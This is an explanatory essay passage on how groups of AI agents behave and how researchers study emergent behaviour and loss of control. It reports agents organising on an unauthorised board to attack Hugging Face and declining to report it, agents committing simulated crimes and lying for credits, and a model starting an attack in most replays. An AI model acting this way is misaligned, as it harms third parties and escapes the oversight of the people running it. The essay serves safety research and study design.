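Large groups of agents have also done what people asked of them. One example is the first Fermat proof, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates to August 7 to 17, 2026. The proof required 29,500 intermediate theorems and ran to 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform the agents used. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take a person 150 days.

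Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, accepted the finished proof, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that it proved the correct statement, so people did not have to read the proof to know that it was right. The platform divided the work into smaller statements, tracked which ones depended on others, and let agents search for results that others had already proved. Martin and colleagues used general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls for the November team of 1,000 agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model completed a proof of the theorem in 30 hours.

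That team was nearly as large as the group on OpenAI's message board, and its agents shared their work too, so size and communication alone are not enough to turn a group of agents into attackers. But the two groups differed in many other ways.

| | Agents on the message board | Agents that wrote the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass separate tests, many of them impossible | Prove one theorem that people had already proved |
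| Communication | A board that OpenAI had not allowed | A platform or database that people had provided |
| Check on the work | The agents guessed how it worked, and guessed wrong | Lean rejects any invalid step |
| Safeguards | OpenAI had reduced them to measure the models' full ability | Anthropic describes several layers for the November team |
| Model | Mostly a research model trained for persistence | Anthropic's models |

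Because all of these differed at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered. Also, one case became known because it went wrong and the other because it succeeded. Even if a proof is valid, some agents may have behaved badly while producing it.

Comparisons within the July case are more informative because agents using the same models and similar instructions had different tasks. The high share of unsolved tasks on the board is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to look for help, but it does not show that they would have attacked Hugging Face if others had not encouraged them.

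How the work was divided may also matter. Anthropic has found that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but badly when they are equals with no settled hierarchy. A mathematical statement that needs a proof is a very clear request. The agents on the message board started with no hierarchy, yet they organised hundreds of members within days, so newer models may already be more capable than this finding suggests.

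*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents and teams more directly by giving them similar work, including sepsis detection software, a news recommender and ten consulting proposals. Teams behaved less safely than single agents, but the gap did not clearly grow or shrink as models became more capable. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent treats a problem as somebody else's. Similarly, the agents in July decided that reporting the attack was not their task.

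Having the agents criticise one another's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The gap closed when Jones made one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, or had a coordinating agent publish written safety requirements. A researcher had set up these teams to do ordinary work, and nobody has tested whether either measure would restrain agents that are stuck on impossible tasks and have organised themselves.

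## What studies of emergent behaviour can and cannot show

Besides investigating incidents, researchers have deliberately studied groups of agents. The design of a study largely determines whether it can show that a pattern can occur, how often it occurs, what causes it, or that it would cause people to lose control of AI. News reports often treat the results as evidence about whether people will lose control.

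| Design | Can it occur? | How often? | What causes it? | Would people lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory game | Yes, in the game | Yes, in the game | Yes, if researchers change one thing at a time | Only if someone in the game tries to steer |
| Open-ended simulated society | Yes, in the simulation | Only with many runs | Only if researchers rerun it with one thing changed | Only if someone tries to steer |
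| Observation of deployed agents | Yes, if agents and not people did it | Yes, for that platform and period | Seldom, because many things change at once | Only if someone tried to intervene |
| Incident report | Yes, in real use | Seldom, because uneventful runs go uncounted | Partly, from logs and replays | Yes, for that case |

All four designs deal mainly with emergent behaviour in groups. To study abilities that appear with scale, researchers need to compare smaller and larger models.

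### A laboratory game

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that share a resource with strangers, such as an online service that slows down for everyone if too many assistants use it heavily. The researchers asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. Half of the strategies were meant to serve the group and half to serve a selfish user. The models then turned their strategies into 9,216 short programs, which played the games in groups of up to 256.

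In the simplest game, each of n players has one unit per round, which it can keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players:

payoff = 2 × (number of contributors) / n, plus 1 if the player kept its unit.

In the first game, each player gets 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only 2/n of the unit it puts in, where n is the number of players. That is half the unit in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. In the second game, at least half of the players must contribute to avert a disaster. In the third, players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

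Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who compared results and tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table shows the final total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
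| Averting a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, 81% to 91% of users ended up with selfish assistants. The researchers changed only the group size and repeated each simulation many times, so this is good evidence that group size caused the difference from smaller groups. The runs with groups of 64 also had similar results, which made the bad outcome easy to predict.

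It is less clear how much of the decline was due to the language models. In any one round of the first game, a player gets more by keeping the unit than by contributing it, whatever the others do. Game theory would therefore predict a similar decline among trivial programs that always contribute or always keep. The simulated users could choose only programs that the three models had written, so there is no baseline of trivial programs.

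The study is more informative about the models where it compares them. Gemini's programs harvested the shared resource well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, they reached only 50% on the payoff scale, even when every program was meant to serve the group. A developer who tested only small groups would have missed this poorer performance.

The games are very simple, but their simplicity let the researchers check how each program responded to every possible history of a short game. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not as predictions of what deployed assistants will do. They measured welfare rather than control. Every simulated user could switch assistants, and many did, but no single user could restore cooperation.

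### Simulated societies

Press reports in November 2026 described AI societies that had collapsed into violence. They were based on *Emergence World*, a report that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) had released in June. The researchers ran five versions of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them talk, publish and vote on laws. The tools also let them punch, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited these acts. An agent died if it ran out of energy, and recharging cost credits. The roles and rules were the same in every town, and only the models differed.

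The table combines their figures with Yetman's (2026) crime counts for three of the towns, from *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*. The last column shows how many lies the researchers confirmed from the town's records. In most of these, an agent begged for credits while it still had some.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
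| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| A mix of all four | 3 | 237 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |

These totals are misleading because the Grok agents were all dead within four days. Until then they committed about 46 crimes a day, the same rate as the Gemini agents. Claude's agents told the most confirmed lies in total, about 1.2 a day, but the Grok agents told at least one a day.

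Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say its general character stayed the same, though they give figures for only one run of each. This suggests that the choice of model made a large difference under these instructions. But they used cheaper models, and they say their results do not establish causes or rank the models.

The instructions also encouraged conflict. They told an agent called Anchor to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". They told every agent that it could gain influence by punching or intimidating others, but also that violence was criminal.

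Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model and ran it 79 times under various rules. They were testing their own product, which blocks forbidden actions, but some of their findings help interpret the original. In two studies, Anchor committed 90% and 86% of the crimes. Across three runs with identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and the number of survivors from two to seven.

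In another run, the product blocked every crime, but seven of the ten agents still died from lack of energy. Hyland-Wood and colleagues think that lack of energy, not crime, also killed the agents in the original Grok town. That town recorded 183 crimes before its agents died out, but this sequence doesn't show that the violence killed them.

Anchor's instructions are only part of the explanation, however. Anchor committed only three of the 237 crimes in the original mixed town, where Gemini ran it. An instruction's effect can depend on the model receiving it and on the other agents present.

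Akkil and colleagues conclude from the mixed town that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude's rate rose from zero to 0.04%, which was three crimes by a single agent. But Grok ran all ten roles in its own town and three in the mixed one, and Anchor was not among the three. The two towns therefore differ in Grok's roles as well as in the agents around it. Comparing the same three roles in both towns, using the published logs, would partly correct for this.

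Open-ended simulations can still show things that games cannot. Emergence AI's own account of its project, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, argues that short tests miss coalitions, drift and other patterns that take weeks to form. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers can read what the agents write to one another and ask them about it, which they cannot do with most complex systems. It also says that a result should count as emergent only if it survives changes to incidental details of the set-up. Reruns like those of Hyland-Wood and colleagues can check this.

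### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that the site had 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments by the end of March. In its first days, agents seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos against humanity and invent a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

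Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of this came from people. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at regular intervals. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval.

Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a CoV of about 0.2, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have a CoV of 1.3. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six widespread subjects, including the religion and the manifestos. None of the six subjects came from a clearly autonomous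 account.

This undermines the claim that the agents produced these stories on their own, but it doesn't show that people wrote them. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation, but notes that an automated agent may post irregularly because someone mentioned it or because its owner's laptop shut down. If an agent posts every hour from nine to five and its owner then switches the laptop off until morning, its CoV is about 1.8, so Li's test would class it as human-influenced even if nobody told it what to write.

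Li's main check on the test is also unclear, because Li gives two contradictory explanations of the results. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents in again. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first, as one would expect if people were running them. But Li also attributes a high share of regular accounts over the next few days to agents that needed no new login and returned before the people did.

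An agent that behaves with perfect regularity may still be doing what a person wants. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so a harmful post may not reflect any intention of the agent's own. Researchers disagree about how to treat this human influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction, while *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* says that its data cannot show which accounts are autonomous agents and which are operated by people.

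Researchers can avoid this problem by putting their own agents on the platform. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, including one with default settings, and changed one setting at a time. The personality file had the largest effect. The average length of posts and comments ranged from 9 to 261 words across personality files, compared with 92 to 216 across models. The shortest posts came from an agent told to speak rarely, so an effect from the file is unsurprising. With only one agent per setting, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

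Larger studies of Moltbook show patterns but seldom their causes. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. The agents may have responded to the reward, or their owners may have seen the upvotes and asked for more posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) gets closer to causes by examining what happened when the agents' instructions changed. Firm limits changed their behaviour overnight, but gentle advice had little effect. Flattery and uniform vocabulary persisted through the changes, which suggests that these traits come from the models. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) names as its most important gap the lack of a comparison with a human forum, which is needed to tell which patterns are peculiar to AI.

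Observation has the advantage that the agents have real owners and nobody designed the platform to produce a particular result. Moltbook also provides a little evidence about control. Its operators could take the whole network offline, but the breach had let outsiders post as any agent, so owners had temporarily lost control of what appeared under their agents' names.

### What an incident report adds

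Only incident reports describe people losing control of AI systems outside an experiment. The reports on the July 2026 attack describe such a loss of control, along with conduct that few researchers would have thought to test for. But people investigate incidents because something went wrong, so these reports are of little use for estimating how often agents misbehave.

Replays can supply some of the missing numbers. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite Anthropic's replays of the UK AI Security Institute incident. The model involved began the attack in 83% of its replays, while newer Claude models did so in between 0% and 13% of theirs. These rates apply only to that situation. Replaying a single agent's run is also much easier to set up than replaying July's message board.

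### Whether the agents have anything at stake

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, object to a whole class of these studies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn by predicting text.
2. A predictor gains or loses nothing from the events it predicts.
3. Cooperation is a problem only for those who could do better by acting against the group.
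4. Language-model agents can therefore imitate cooperation or betrayal without facing the choice that makes people cooperate or betray.

They accept that groups of language models form conventions and other emergent patterns, since these can form without a conflict of interest. They doubt only that such groups can stand in for people when interests conflict.

The researchers tested part of this with 540 agents from three model families. Groups of four agents drew on what they believed was a limited common supply for eight periods. Some agents had a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 each period, and left the game if the reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, these agents had to draw an average of at least 13.75 units per period (50 + 8 × 13.75 = 8 × 20). Between 22% and 32% of them, depending on the model, drew too little and went bankrupt. When the researchers asked all 540 agents how they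 would respond to others' withdrawals, none answered like a free rider, whereas about 30% of people did in a different game.

Downes and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in this experiment. Every agent received whatever it asked for, and no agent's withdrawals affected any other. There was nobody to exploit, so the lack of free riders shows little. The bankruptcies are more informative, because the agents seem to have acted out a familiar story about sharing a resource and overlooked the one limit that applied to them. An agent that posts a manifesto against humanity may also be repeating a familiar story from its training text. Researchers could test for this by changing the story but keeping the rewards the same.

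The argument is a good reason not to treat simulated towns as models of human society, but it gives less reassurance that people can keep control of AI agents. People can lose control of agents that merely imitate conflict if those agents have real tools. Besides training the agents in the July attack to predict text, OpenAI had rewarded them for results, which may give an agent something closer to a stake in the outcome.

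### Alarming and reassuring results

Apart from the mean-field experiments, few of these studies include a single-agent baseline. For example, Akkil and colleagues did not place one agent among scripted neighbours, so they cannot say how many of the crimes would have happened without other AI agents.

The studies also provide almost no evidence about self-improvement. Willis and colleagues tested programs that never changed. Wilson and colleagues stopped their agents from editing their own personality files, because such edits had made other agents' behaviour drift. In the simulated towns, agents could add new tools if 70% of voters approved, but they added only two across all five towns, and few agents used either.

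No one tried to steer the agents in the original towns, either. The town had a police station, but reporting a crime was designed to have no effect. A count of crimes therefore measures how agents behave when nothing stops them. The researchers could also have ended the simulation at any time. Yet the OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, labels the experiment an incident or hazard. Yetman takes the experiment as a sign that commercial models might ignore other limits too. The simulation is a reason to test for that, but it does not show that anyone has lost control or would lose it.

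Calm results are just as easy to over-interpret. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but all of its agents died. Claude's agents committed no crimes, but some lied for money, and nobody tested whether they would have accepted a correction. A few calm runs can also miss a disaster. If a society stays calm in all three independent runs, the true chance of collapse could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. After ten calm runs, the upper limit is still 26%.

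### A study that would test control directly

To measure control, a study has to include someone who tries to exercise it. Suppose 20 agents run the buying, pricing and deliveries of a simulated shop on a sealed network. At a random moment in each run, a human supervisor tells them to drop a supplier and cancel its open orders. The study then measures control as the share of runs in which the agents comply within an hour without causing more damage than the supervisor can repair.

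In the control condition, the 20 agents cannot communicate with one another or change their own notes, tools or code. Three other conditions allow communication, self-editing or both, with the same model, tasks and computing budget. Each run of 20 agents counts as one observation. If corrections succeeded in 95% of runs in the control condition and 85% in another, the researchers would need about 140 runs of each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

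Before each run, forecasters who have seen only tests of single agents would predict what the group will do. If their forecasts are less accurate when agents communicate, that supports premise 2. If they are less accurate when agents edit themselves, and new tests cannot keep up with the changes, that supports premise 3.

To test premise 4, the researchers would give half of the supervisors, chosen at random, a forecast made by running copies of the group of agents ahead of time. If the forecasts are accurate but these supervisors correct the agents no more often than the others do, poor prediction does not limit control in this shop. If they correct the agents more often, premise 4 gains support, at least for this kind of work.

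The researchers should include some impossible tasks, since those seem to have led the agents in July to look for help. They should also use scripted agents to check that one agent's choices affect the others, which would have caught the flaw in the experiment by Downes and colleagues. Then they should repeat the study with other models and differently worded instructions.

Even so, the study could show only a temporary loss of control over a simulated shop, which its owners can always switch off. A real company that has depended on its agents for years may no longer have that option. It could find out by switching the agents off for a day and seeing what the staff can still do.
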